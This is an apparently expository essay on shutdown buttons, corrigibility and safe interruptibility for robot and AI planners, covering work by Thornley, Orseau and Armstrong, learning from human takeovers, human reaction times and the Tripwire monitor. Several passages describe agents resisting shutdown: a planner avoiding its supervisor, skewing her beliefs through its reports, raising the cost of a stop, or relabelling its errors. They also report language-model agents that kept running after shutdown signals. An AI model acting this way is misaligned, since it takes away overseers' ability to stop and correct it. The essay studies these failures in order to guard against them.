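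Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without a stop, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after one. Thornley also finds that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button. A planner that counts every delivery until closing time has more to lose from a permanent stop than one that counts only the current tray. Giving the tray robot one delivery at a time would therefore be an easy precaution.

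Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop could likewise change what an agent expects to happen if it continues, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent to disobeying them. This is a fair criticism of applying the theorem to every planner, but it helps only if engineers have managed to build in a concern for people's wishes, which the tray robot lacks because it scores only deliveries.

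*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping the usual assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. It suggests training agents to have preferences only between "same-length trajectories", courses of events that last equally long before shutdown. The tray robot could prefer a smooth minute to a clumsy one, and five productive minutes to five wasted ones. It would have no preference between stopping after one minute and stopping after five.

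Lacking a preference between two things is different from valuing them equally. If the robot valued a one-minute run and a five-minute run equally, adding a point to the longer one would make the robot prefer it, but if it had no preference between them, it might still have none after the point was added. Together with some further conditions, this lack of preference leads the robot to maximise its expected score while ignoring how likely each length is. The detour behind the partition would lower the robot's score whether the run was short or long, and its only benefit would be a better chance of a long run, so the robot would have no reason to take it.

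Thorstad describes an early test by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in simple grid worlds. They designed the rewards to make the agents choose at random between shorter and longer runs, and collect as many coins as possible in whichever length they chose. The agents did almost as well as possible on both measures.

Thorstad argues that this training has a drawback, because there are often good reasons to prefer a longer run. In one of his examples, an agent can collect more coins by extending its run from two steps to five. An agent trained in this way still chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer run offers. A tray robot with the same neutrality might have no incentive to recharge its battery before the evening rush. Engineers could schedule the recharging themselves, but they would have to foresee every case in which staying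 on was useful.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with uncertainty about what people want. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which the machine assists a person, and requires that the machine always prefer some other option to blocking a requested shutdown. Developers could instead reward deference directly during training. According to *The Veto Variable*, Christiano argues that such training could plausibly make corrigibility stable, so that a planner would keep deferring in new situations. This would be simpler than changing the structure of the planner's preferences, but it would need testing in situations unlike those in training.

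### A pause button and a destroy button

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the robot a different goal, to maintain people's power to achieve whatever they may want. The robot does not need to find out what they want. For each person, it estimates how well they could attain each of a wide range of possible goals, and combines the results into a measure of their power in bits. A guest who could reliably have the glasses brought to any one of four tables would have two bits. The overall score gives extra weight to people with little power.

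In one example, the robot can enable or disable each of two buttons. One pauses the robot until the person presses the button again, and the other destroys the robot. For most settings of the model, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. Both buttons give the person more choices, but destroying the robot would permanently end the help it gives her.

The robot may also disable the pause button if it expects her to use either button too often, or if she depends too heavily on the robot. A restaurant could manage without its tray robot for an hour, so that robot would probably leave the pause button working. The result is more worrying for a robot that helps a disabled person in and out of bed, because that person would lose a great deal of power in a pause and may also have the greatest need to be able to stop the robot.

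The same objective sometimes leads the robot to ask for confirmation before obeying an order. In one calculation, where people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, the robot does best by asking for confirmation once. Asking first is sensible when the order is to throw away a guest's belongings, but it could be dangerous when the order is to stop, so a robot with this objective should stop first and ask afterwards.

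"Destroy" could also cover actions such as permanently deleting the planner's software or replacing it with another company's. An owner must be able to do these things, so a planner that might disable the means to do them is not fully corrigible in Soares and colleagues' sense. Heitzig and Potham treat these behaviours as consequences of their formula and leave empirical tests to later work.

### Why a stop below the planner is still necessary

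An engineer could reply that a stop circuit works whatever the planner's score, and that a planner limited to skills such as "carry tray" cannot rewire a relay. Soares and colleagues agree that simple agents are easy to shut down at the press of a button. They think the problem begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating the people who might press the button, or creating other agents without one.

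In experiments, agents based on language models, including one controlling a robot dog, sometimes kept running after a shutdown signal, although Thorstad considers the evidence from such experiments limited. A circuit below the planner would stop the motors whether or not the planner accepted the signal, so a robot that works among people should have one before anyone tries to design a corrigible objective for it.

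But the circuit acts only after someone triggers it, and the planner can affect whether anyone does. It could choose a route that avoids the manager, as in Carey's model. A permission system like the one on Boston Dynamics' Spot reduces this problem, because the robot stops when it loses contact with its supervisor. The planner could also influence what the manager believes. If she relies on its reports and they always describe the floor as clear, she may never press the button. A camera she controls would be a better source.

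A planner could also increase the loss from stopping. If it drives so fast with a full tray that any stop would lose 25 points, a rational manager will let it continue even when continuing loses 20. The button still works, but she has good reason not to use it. Engineers can prevent this by limiting speed and load so that the loss from a stop is always acceptable, and by enforcing those limits outside the planner.

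The circuit may not reach everything the planner has started. A food lift could keep moving after the robot has stopped, so the stop has to cover it too. Soares and colleagues also ask whether an agent shut down while constructing a building should release its heavy machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or stay partly active for hours to take down what it has built. For the tray robot, someone has to decide in advance whether the arm may finish lowering the tray.

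Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that has a reason to resist its creators and merely lacks the means. Even if the tray robot's stop circuit works perfectly, a planner that scores only deliveries will calculate the same scores when a waiter restarts the robot, and will probably choose the same plan. The planner in the off-switch game would treat the stop as evidence. If the manager errs 5 per cent of the time, her stop would reduce the probability that the delivery is good from 0.7 to about 0.11, and the expected value of continuing from +1 to about −17. That planner would leave the tray where it was until somebody gave it new information, for example by drying the floor and telling it so.

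## The warehouse robot that learns from being interrupted

The planner in the off-switch game calculates what it would lose by being stopped before anyone presses the button. A robot can also learn to avoid stops without this foresight, because stops have lowered its rewards in the past. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that have led to higher rewards. If people keep interrupting one activity, that activity earns less, and the program may drop it.

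Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate this with a warehouse robot. It can stay inside and sort boxes, which earns 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which is more important and earns 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip therefore appears to be worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

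This is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside. The same would happen wherever rain interrupted more than 40 per cent of trips. The person only meant to bring the robot in from the rain, but taught it to give up its more important job.

As long as the interruptions continue, 100 rounds of sorting earn 60 points and 100 trips outside earn about 50, so the robot is right to prefer sorting by its own score. Orseau and Armstrong still want it to go outside, because they regard the interruptions as external to the task. Their approach therefore deliberately gives up some reward to keep the robot behaving as its designers intended.

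### What safe interruptibility means

A learning robot is safely interruptible if being interrupted does not bias what it learns. In Orseau and Armstrong's definition, its own choices must eventually become as good as those of a robot that nobody will ever interrupt again. It should not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. The definition concerns the long run, so a safely interruptible robot may still behave oddly for a while.

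Their main idea is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. When the person presses the button, a substitute policy, such as "shut down", takes over from the robot's own policy. The probability that the robot takes action a is then

θI × (probability of a under the substitute policy) + (1 − θI) × (probability of a under its own policy)

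The variable I is 1 when someone has called for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the robot acts on the call. The learning program processes a shutdown as if the robot had chosen it.

A robot that takes interruptions into account when maximising its reward is not always safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example in which the robot can take two routes. The first earns 1 point per step but passes through a place where an interruption can force a worthless action. The second earns 0.9 points per step and avoids that place. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the robot does best by taking the second route forever.

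### Why Q-learning ignores the rain and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning methods. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the program moves the old estimate a little towards a new one. Q-learning uses

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the adjustment and γ sets how much later rewards count. The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new situation. Sarsa uses

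Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

A simplified version of the warehouse shows the difference this makes. Going outside earns no points in itself. Once outside, the robot either carries in a box for 1 point or shuts down for 0, and both actions end the round. Suppose the table already has the correct values for these two actions, γ is 1, α is 0.1, and the current estimate for going outside is 0.8. These settings are invented, but the rewards are Orseau and Armstrong's.

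| Method | Estimate after a dry trip | Estimate after an interrupted trip | Average in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Sarsa | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.5 |

Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside, which is still carrying a box, even though the robot has just shut down, while Sarsa uses the value of the shutdown. Over many trips, Q-learning comes to value going outside more than sorting, and Sarsa comes to value it less. Researchers call Q-learning off-policy because it can learn the best behaviour while the robot is doing something else. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of what the robot actually does, including interruptions.

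Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa fixes this by changing one term, drawing the next action a′ from the robot's own policy even when an interruption forces the robot to do something else. After a rainy trip, the update would almost always use "carry a box", so the estimate would rise to 0.82, as it does under Q-learning.

Both methods depend on how the robot records an interruption. If the entry for a rainy trip is "shut down, reward 0", the value of carrying a box is unaffected. If it is "carry a box, reward 0", even Q-learning will learn that carrying boxes is worth 0.5. A robot whose stop circuit bypasses its software may record the second entry, because the last command the software issued was to carry the box. The circuit should therefore notify the learning program when it stops the robot. This notification does not need a performance level, since the stop works without it.

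### Conditions on exploration and interruptions

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The robot must also keep trying every action in every situation, although it may do so less and less often. Constant interruptions could prevent this. If someone stopped the robot every time it went outside, it would never learn the reward for carrying a box.

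Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by letting the robot ignore some interruptions early on, and raising θ towards 1 as it learns. In one version of their schedule, on its nth visit to a situation the robot picks an action at random with probability 1/√n and ignores an interruption with probability 1/√n. With two actions to choose from, the probability of trying a particular one is then at least

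1/2 × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/(2n)

The sum of these probabilities grows without limit as n increases, so the robot never stops trying either action. But it would still ignore one interruption in ten on the hundredth visit, and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth.

Nobody could use this schedule for an emergency stop, but El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) explain in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that it covers a worst case in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step. In the warehouse, half the trips are dry, so the robot could obey every interruption and still get plenty of practice at carrying boxes. If people always stopped a robot at the same doorway, it would never learn what lies beyond, but that may be what they want.

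Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. A very capable learner therefore need not learn to resist interruptions. They leave open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible, and give policy search, which adjusts a robot's behaviour directly, as an uncertain case. They also exclude scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m. A robot should prepare for those, for example by not starting a long trip just before the shutdown.

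### Several robots learning at once

A robot can also learn from interruptions to other machines. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn rewards for speed and get a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because this keeps Adam from braking. Adam's brake still works, but he can't use it safely when he needs to slow down for snow.

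The problem remains even if each car uses a learning method that is safely interruptible on its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose a different test, dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that the agents keep exploring and that the way they update their estimates after a given step does not depend on how likely interruptions are.

Q-learning passes this test if every agent observes the others' actions, because Bob's car can then attribute a slow stretch to Adam's braking, but it fails if each agent observes only its own. The remedy is to signal every agent whenever any agent is interrupted, and have them all discard that step.

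Discarding data from interrupted steps can bias what a robot learns. If a warehouse worker stops a robot only after it has slipped on a ramp, discarding those steps removes every slip, and the ramp appears safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that their method avoids this bias when the decision to interrupt depends on the situation and the chosen actions but not on the step's outcome. People watching a real robot often react to outcomes, so they can easily violate this condition.

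### Takeovers as training data

Much of robot learning treats interruptions as lessons. In imitation learning, a program copies actions that people have demonstrated, but small errors can lead the robot into situations that nobody demonstrated. With DAgger, a method from 2011, an expert specifies what to do in the situations the robot actually reaches. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces the methods that followed. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how novel and risky the situation is. Sirius uses each takeover both as a correction and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot.

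Methods that learn from interruptions often assume that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake, and that doing nothing means they approve. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) questions both assumptions. The first fails in the case of the rain in the warehouse, and the second fails when a supervisor doesn't step in because she is looking at her phone. *MILE* (2025) instead models the decision to intervene as depending on the effort involved, how bad the outcome could be and what the person expects the robot to do. The supervisor has to act before the robot moves, so she may interrupt a good plan because she guessed wrong about what the robot would do.

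Recent systems apply these ideas to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task, and the training program uses these estimates to label the robot's actions as good or bad, but always labels human corrections as good. With this training, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and more than doubled its hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling assumes experts' corrections are always good, and that taking over mid-task is disruptive even for experts.

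The assumption does not always hold. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot through about 2,000 attempts at three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stalled. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, judged by an estimate of the best result achievable from each point.

One response is to use corrections as a guide without copying them exactly. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the movement the robot proposed and the correction, and measures how consistent the corrections are in each direction. If people always move a plug the same distance sideways but lift it to different heights, the robot has to stay close to their sideways movement but can choose its own height. With the same amount of new data, BEE succeeded in an average of 91.2 per cent of attempts across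 four tasks, compared with 57.5 per cent for a method that records the correction in place of the robot's proposal. On one task, charging a phone, the other method reached 96.7 per cent with about three times as much new data.

Developers are also training whole fleets this way. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the experience of 16 two-armed robots, including occasional human interventions. They report an average success rate of 95 per cent on eight tasks.

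### ROVE, a humanoid trained on takeovers

Taking over a humanoid is harder than taking over a robot arm, because the operator has to match its whole body. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, was designed for this problem. A supervisor watches the robot work and pauses its policy when she sees a likely failure. An operator with a headset and motion-capture equipment copies the robot's pose as closely as possible, and the supervisor then hands over control. A filter smooths the handover so the joints do not jerk. The developers later cut the pause out of the recording.

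The rest of the recording consists of the robot's own attempt, an adaptation stage in which the operator hesitates or pulls the hands back, and a recovery stage in which the task advances again. The penalty is 1 point for each ordinary step, zero for success, and 500 for an unassisted failure. A takeover also carries a 500-point penalty, which the training program applies at the end of the adaptation stage.

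A network learns to estimate how well a task is going from these scores and from videos of people doing similar tasks. Its estimates lean towards the better outcomes in the data, so that clumsy takeovers do not lower them. The training program then labels roughly the best 30 per cent of short movement sequences as good and the rest as bad, whether a person or the robot produced them. The robot's policy learns from both kinds, and the program steers it towards the good ones when it runs.

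Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, the success rate for erasing marks from a whiteboard rose from 45 to 80 per cent (9 to 16 of 20 trials), and the rate for putting bread into a toaster rose from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent (17 to 26 of 30). HG-DAgger, which copied every human action in the same kind of recordings, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations. The robot it controlled often hesitated, apparently because it had learned the operators' hesitation along with their corrections.

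The timing of the penalty may matter too. In a variant of the whiteboard test, applying the 500-point penalty at the moment of takeover instead of after the adaptation stage reduced success from 65 to 50 per cent, but this is weak evidence because the difference is only three trials in 20. The tests did not include tasks that combine walking and handling objects, and *ROVE* notes that the safety of interventions in such tasks still needs work.

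A penalty of 500 points for every takeover is the opposite of safe interruptibility because it trains the robot to avoid situations in which people intervene. The penalty is reasonable for the whiteboard robot because its supervisor intervenes only when it is failing, and it can avoid her interventions only by erasing better. A robot that chooses its own routes through a warehouse could also avoid interventions by staying where its supervisor rarely goes.

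### Which stops should teach the robot something

The two approaches make different assumptions about why people interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have chosen the right rewards and that the interruption is unrelated to the task. Training on takeovers assumes that the robot was doing something wrong. People will stop a working robot for both reasons, and treating the two kinds of stop alike gives bad results.

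Suppose the warehouse robot makes 100 trips. Rain interrupts 50 of them, and a worker stops the robot on another 10 because it is about to hit a shelf. It delivers a box on the remaining 40. As before, the robot chooses between making a trip and sorting for 0.6.

| How the learning program counts the stops | Apparent value of a trip | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 as failures | 40/100 = 0.4 | To stay inside |
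| Only the 10 near the shelf as failures | 40/50 = 0.8 | To go outside, and that its route past the shelf is costly |
| None, leaving out all 60 trips | 40/40 = 1 | To go outside, and nothing about the shelf |

The robot should learn from a stop that its behaviour prompted, but not from one the person would have made whatever the robot was doing, such as a stop for rain or the end of a shift. It usually shouldn't learn from a stop made because someone was walking past, unless it was driving straight at them.

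The robot's rewards may also be incomplete. If rain can damage its electronics and the rewards don't account for this, the designers could add a penalty for getting wet and let the robot learn to wait for dry weather. This would be better than letting it learn from interruptions, because the penalty would apply whether or not anyone was there to stop it, so the robot would gain nothing by avoiding people.

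A person's actions after taking over should also be sorted by purpose. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes withdrawing a robot to protect something from demonstrating how to recover the task. If a worker pulls the arm away from a colleague's hand, the movement is a good example of moving out of the way, but a robot that copied it as a way of picking up boxes would learn to back away from the boxes.

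### Recording the reason for a stop

A button press doesn't indicate why the operator interrupted the robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), some participants supervising a robot as it navigated said they stepped in because of walls and dead ends, and others because of inefficient driving. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping.

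*Physical AI* recommends recording the robot's own work, the intervention and the resumed work as separate segments, along with what triggered the takeover, what the robot proposed, what it did and how the attempt ended. A job that the robot finishes after an intervention should still count as assisted. For the warehouse, an entry might be: "Worker's stop button; robot proposed turning left; robot shut down; reason: about to hit shelf; restarted by worker after moving the robot."

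The device that triggered the stop indicates part of the reason. A stop triggered by a rain sensor needs no further explanation. A scanner shows that something came close, but judging whether the robot was at fault also requires its speed and direction. Someone pressing an emergency button has no time to choose a reason from a menu, so the system should ask for one afterwards, perhaps when the person resets the stop. The answer should not delay the stop or count as permission to restart. The planner should not be able to edit the answer, because it could then avoid the penalty for near-collisions by relabelling them as rain, without driving any better.

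People will sometimes stop the robot without ever giving a reason. It seems safest to leave these stops out of training until a person has reviewed them. If the robot was at fault, it will probably make the same mistake again and someone can label the next stop, whereas penalising it for stops that weren't its fault could teach it to avoid the people who make them. This default slows learning, and it is acceptable only if people can keep catching the mistake in time.

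*Physical AI* warns that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean that a robot is improving if failures increase. A warehouse robot that had learned to stay indoors would never be stopped in the rain, so the owner would have to count the boxes left outside as well as the stops.

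## How quickly people stop an erring robot, and robots that stop themselves

The worker who stopped the warehouse robot just before it hit a shelf needed time to react, and the robot kept moving during that time. Experiments suggest that people react in less than half a second when they expect a mistake and it is obvious. They can take much longer when a robot smoothly carries out the wrong action.

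### Watching a robot pick up the wrong bottle

In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) studied this second kind of mistake at the Honda Research Institute Europe. Their 33 participants were mostly students and researchers in engineering and the natural sciences. Each participant stood across a table from a two-armed robot with a screen for a face, told it to put a bottle or a spray can on a red or white plate, and had to say "stop" if it got the task wrong.

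A language model interpreted the instructions, and the experimenters had prompted it to misunderstand certain words. In each round of three tasks, the robot did one correctly, picked up the wrong object in another, and put the right object on the wrong plate in the third.

Each participant completed two rounds, in random order. In one, the screen showed plain eyes that turned towards whatever the robot was attending to. In the other, each pupil also showed a mirrored camera image of that object or place. Once the robot had grasped the bottle, the plate it had chosen appeared in its eyes before the arm moved there. Nobody told the participants what the eyes were for. An earlier experiment, *Virtual Reflections on a Dynamic 2D Eye Model Improve Spatial Reference Identification* (2024), had found that such reflections helped people in a group tell whom an on-screen character was looking at.

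| Mistake | Mean stop time, plain eyes | Mean stop time, with reflections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.52 s | 4.66 s | 0.86 s |
| Wrong plate | 15.76 s | 14.58 s | 1.18 s |

Across both mistakes, the difference between the displays was statistically significant (F(1,124) = 6.13, p < 0.05). The analysis found no sign that the reflections helped more with one mistake than with the other (F(1,124) = 0.15, p = 0.70). The analysis seems to have treated the stop times as independent, although each person supplied up to four of them. A test that compared each person's own stop times would have suited the experiment better.

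The clock started when the robot's software began the task, so these times include the period before the robot did anything wrong and are not reaction times. The difference between the displays is more informative, because the experimenters kept the timing of the robot's movements the same in every trial.

For the wrong plate, a few people may account for much of the difference. Some participants with the reflections stopped the robot about ten seconds earlier than anyone did with plain eyes. Three such people in a group of 33 would lower the group's average by about 0.9 seconds. Most of the others seemed to notice the wrong plate in the robot's eyes but waited for the arm to move towards it. Krüger and colleagues suggest that the eyes show what the robot is looking at but not why, since it might only be scanning the table.

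The participants had been told to look for mistakes, had nothing else to do, and saw a mistake in two out of three tasks. Someone supervising a robot that errs once a week would probably be slower. But each round lasted only about five minutes, and people who worked with the robot every day might learn to trust its eyes and stop it sooner. The published results also omit how often people stopped the robot when it was right. A display could shorten stop times by making people quicker to say "stop" without helping them recognise mistakes.

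### How far the robot travels in the meantime

Robot standards have long limited an arm to 250 millimetres per second when someone is programming it at close range. At that speed, an arm moving continuously would cover 1.38 metres in 5.52 seconds and about 1.17 metres in 4.66 seconds. The reflections would shorten that distance by about 21 centimetres for the first mistake and 30 for the second. That could be enough to keep a bottle off the wrong plate, but it would still be unsafe to stand within a metre of an arm and rely on noticing its errors.

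People react much faster to an obvious error. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) reports an experiment in which nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and hit a button whenever it went past its usual stopping point. They took about 400 milliseconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second, 310 at 25 and 250 at 45. Faster overruns were easier to see, but the quicker reactions did not fully offset the arm's speed, and the average overrun grew from 6 to 10.9 centimetres. The men had practised and the arm overran often, three times in every 20 to 30 movements, so these results are close to the best that can be expected.

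Helander and colleagues divide the total time into perceiving the movement, deciding whether it is dangerous and moving a hand to the button. They estimate the last part with Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

T_m = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

where D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the button's size and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a four-centimetre button 40 centimetres away, the movement takes between 0.24 and 0.41 seconds. Doubling the size of the button saves about 27 per cent of that.

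An average is also a poor basis for a safety limit, because half the reactions may be slower. In a 1984 Japanese experiment that Helander and colleagues describe, people pressed a button to raise a robot's arm and it came towards them instead. They stopped it after 0.53 seconds on average, but the researchers allowed 1.42 seconds, the average plus two standard deviations. The researchers proposed a limit of 14 centimetres per second, because the arm would then travel just under 20 centimetres in that time, and a worker's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres away during programming. At 25 centimetres per second, a limit Helander and colleagues call "clearly arbitrary", the arm would travel 35.5 centimetres and could hit the worker before she stopped it.

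The machine adds its own delay. Standard Bots' *4 safety*, a manual for an industrial arm, gives a worst-case response of 0.6 seconds for a wired emergency stop and 1.6 seconds for one on a tablet or in a browser, depending on the network. With the 1.42-second allowance for the person, an arm that kept moving at its full 25 centimetres per second until the end would travel about 50 centimetres with the wired button and 75 with the tablet. That difference can be larger than the distance better eyesight would save.

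When someone says "stop" to the Honda robot, it puts down whatever it is holding before it halts. This protects an object such as a bottle and suits an everyday stop, but it would be the wrong response if someone's hand were underneath the object.

### Why people let a doubtful robot carry on

Many participants in the Mirror Eyes experiment waited until they were sure before saying "stop", even though they had little to lose by saying it sooner. In a factory, a stop may hold up a production line while someone clears the alarm, restores power and restarts the program.

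Helander and colleagues model this choice with signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether an uncertain sign is a real warning. An operator can make two kinds of error, stopping a safe movement or letting a dangerous one continue. How much evidence she needs before stopping the robot depends on how often danger occurs and how serious the consequences of each error are for her. If restarting the robot carries a high penalty, or her managers press her to keep the production line moving, she will wait for stronger evidence.

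A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let r be the cost of every stop, including the restart, and L the loss from a mistake that nobody stops. If the operator thinks there is a probability p that the robot is making such a mistake, pressing the button is worthwhile when

p × L > r, or p > r/L

Suppose a robot arm is about to put glasses in the wrong box, and repacking them might take 20 minutes. If restarting the arm takes one minute, the operator should press the stop button as soon as she is 5 per cent sure of the mistake. If restarting takes ten minutes, she should wait until she is 50 per cent sure, and by then the arm may have closed the box.

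When someone could be badly hurt, L is so large that even a slow restart should hardly matter. But people who have learned to tolerate small errors on a line that is slow to restart may also tolerate dangerous ones, since the two can look alike at first.

### A button for short interruptions

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people avoid the emergency stop because of the costly interruption and the restart, and instead let the process run or find an unofficial way around the problem. He proposes an intervention button that briefly suspends the automation while the system stays active in the background. The automation resumes after a preset time or when the person presses the button again, and it signals that it has resumed.

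His main example is the automatic braking system in lorries. When cars join a motorway close in front of a lorry, the system can brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend it only for the junction.

The button is the simplest part of a larger scheme. A person could also take over the controls for a while, or change a threshold for the current case, such as how close a self-parking car may come to a tree. Herrmann wants the interface to always show who is in control and to record each intervention. If drivers press the button at every junction, engineers should change the braking system instead of continuing to rely on drivers to correct it.

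An automatic return makes the lorry driver safer because it restores a safety function, but on a robot arm it restores the movement that could hurt someone. If a worker pauses the glass-packing arm for 30 seconds to remove a cracked glass and needs 40, the arm restarts while her hand is in the box. It would be better to show her a prompt when the time runs out and keep the arm still until she chooses to continue. Using the button would still avoid the slow restart.

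There is little evidence for the proposal so far. Herrmann bases his scheme on theory and examples and reports no experiment. He acknowledges that no empirical studies have established what such an interface requires, and that nobody has built a complete one. The reaction-time experiment does not provide this evidence either, because its participants lost nothing by stopping the arm.

Herrmann considers interventions difficult to study in the laboratory because they respond to rare problems that researchers cannot anticipate or reproduce. Researchers might avoid this difficulty by producing mistakes on demand, as the Mirror Eyes researchers did by prompting the language model. They could repeat that experiment with a restart that takes five seconds for half the participants and five minutes for the rest, and compare how many mistakes each group lets through.

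### How Tripwire lets a planner arrange its own interruptions

A stop button does not help if the person is looking elsewhere or does not realise she is in the way. The planner may not detect the problem either. Many AI planners call a skill and receive no new information until it ends, so if someone moves a plate in the meantime, the robot may put food where the plate used to be. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called TRIP, in which the planner writes a small monitoring program each time it starts an action.

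The loop runs as follows:

1. The planner, a large model that can interpret images, chooses an action and writes a "tripwire", a short Python program containing the conditions that should interrupt the action.
2. While the robot acts, the tripwire examines camera images, distances and the robot's position. It can put simple questions to a smaller, faster model, such as where a person is standing.
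3. If no condition is met, the action continues. Otherwise, TRIP halts the action, holds the robot still and only then wakes the planner, giving it the reason.
4. The planner looks at the scene again, chooses what to do next and keeps or rewrites the tripwire.

On a real arm, a tripwire check took 0.24 seconds on average and a planner's decision took 4.3. At 250 millimetres per second, the arm would travel 6 centimetres during the check and more than a metre during the decision, so it makes sense to stop the arm before consulting the planner. TRIP also stops the robot if the tripwire crashes, takes too long or returns a meaningless answer.

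In one simulated kitchen, the robot had to put a wedge of lemon on a plate next to a woman. The planner located points on her body and wrote a tripwire that would fire if the gripper came within 31 centimetres of them, if she reached towards the gripper, or if eight seconds passed. She reached out to slide the plate away, and the tripwire fired. The planner drew the arm back, found the plate again and finished the task.

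Rewriting the tripwire matters because the events that should trigger it depend on what the planner has decided. For example, if the planner has decided that someone chopping vegetables nearby is not in the way, it needs an alert only if she comes closer, but if it has decided to wait for her, it needs an alert when she leaves.

### The RoboHD test

Chen and colleagues tested TRIP on RoboHD, a set of 168 simulated kitchen scenes. A simulated person disturbs each of 42 tasks in four ways. She blocks the robot's route, moves an object it needs, changes the state of something such as a fridge door, or works close by on her own task. Her movements depend on the robot's progress, so she may close the fridge just as the robot needs it open. Any contact between them counts as failure, even if the robot completes the task.

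The strongest of the four learned policies completed 61.9 per cent of the tasks in an empty kitchen. When a person was there, it completed only 20.8 per cent without touching her. A conventional planner that regained control only between actions raised that figure to 31.0 per cent, and TRIP raised it to 38.7 per cent. Across the 168 scenes, the policy on its own touched the person in 86, the conventional planner in 66 and TRIP in 32.

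The table compares versions of the system that use this policy. Its last column covers only the 150 scenes that at least one of the three methods could complete without a person present. This restriction prevents a robot from getting credit for avoiding the person in a task it could barely begin.

| Version | Tasks completed without contact | Scenes without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 31.0% | 61.3% |
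| TRIP | 38.7% | 81.3% |
| TRIP with a different planner, GPT-6 Astra | 38.1% | 73.8% |
| TRIP, keeping its first tripwire throughout | 33.3% | 61.3% |
| Fixed rule: hold still while the person is within 0.6 m | 16.1% | 86.0% |

Keeping the first tripwire throughout removed all of the safety improvement over the conventional planner. The fixed rule avoided contact most often, mainly because the robot stood still so much of the time. It completed only 27 of the 168 tasks, while TRIP completed 65.

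In trials with a real arm, one of the researchers blocked its path or took away the mug or towel it was trying to hang up. TRIP succeeded in 25 of 40 attempts, the conventional planner in 5 and the policy alone in 1. This is a large difference, but the researcher knew the system and the trials covered only two tasks. The simulation also pauses while the models compute, so its figures leave out delays that would occur in a real kitchen. An episode with 1.5 minutes of robot movement took about 12 minutes to run.

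### When the planner chooses what can interrupt it

A tripwire can stop the robot only for something the planner included. In the lemon task, the planner had recorded points on the woman's body as fixed positions in the kitchen when it last looked. If she had then walked round to the other side of the robot, the distance check would still have used the place where she had been standing. In another episode, a tripwire fired at a spot the person had just left. That false alarm wasted a few seconds, but failing to fire when a person is too close could injure them.

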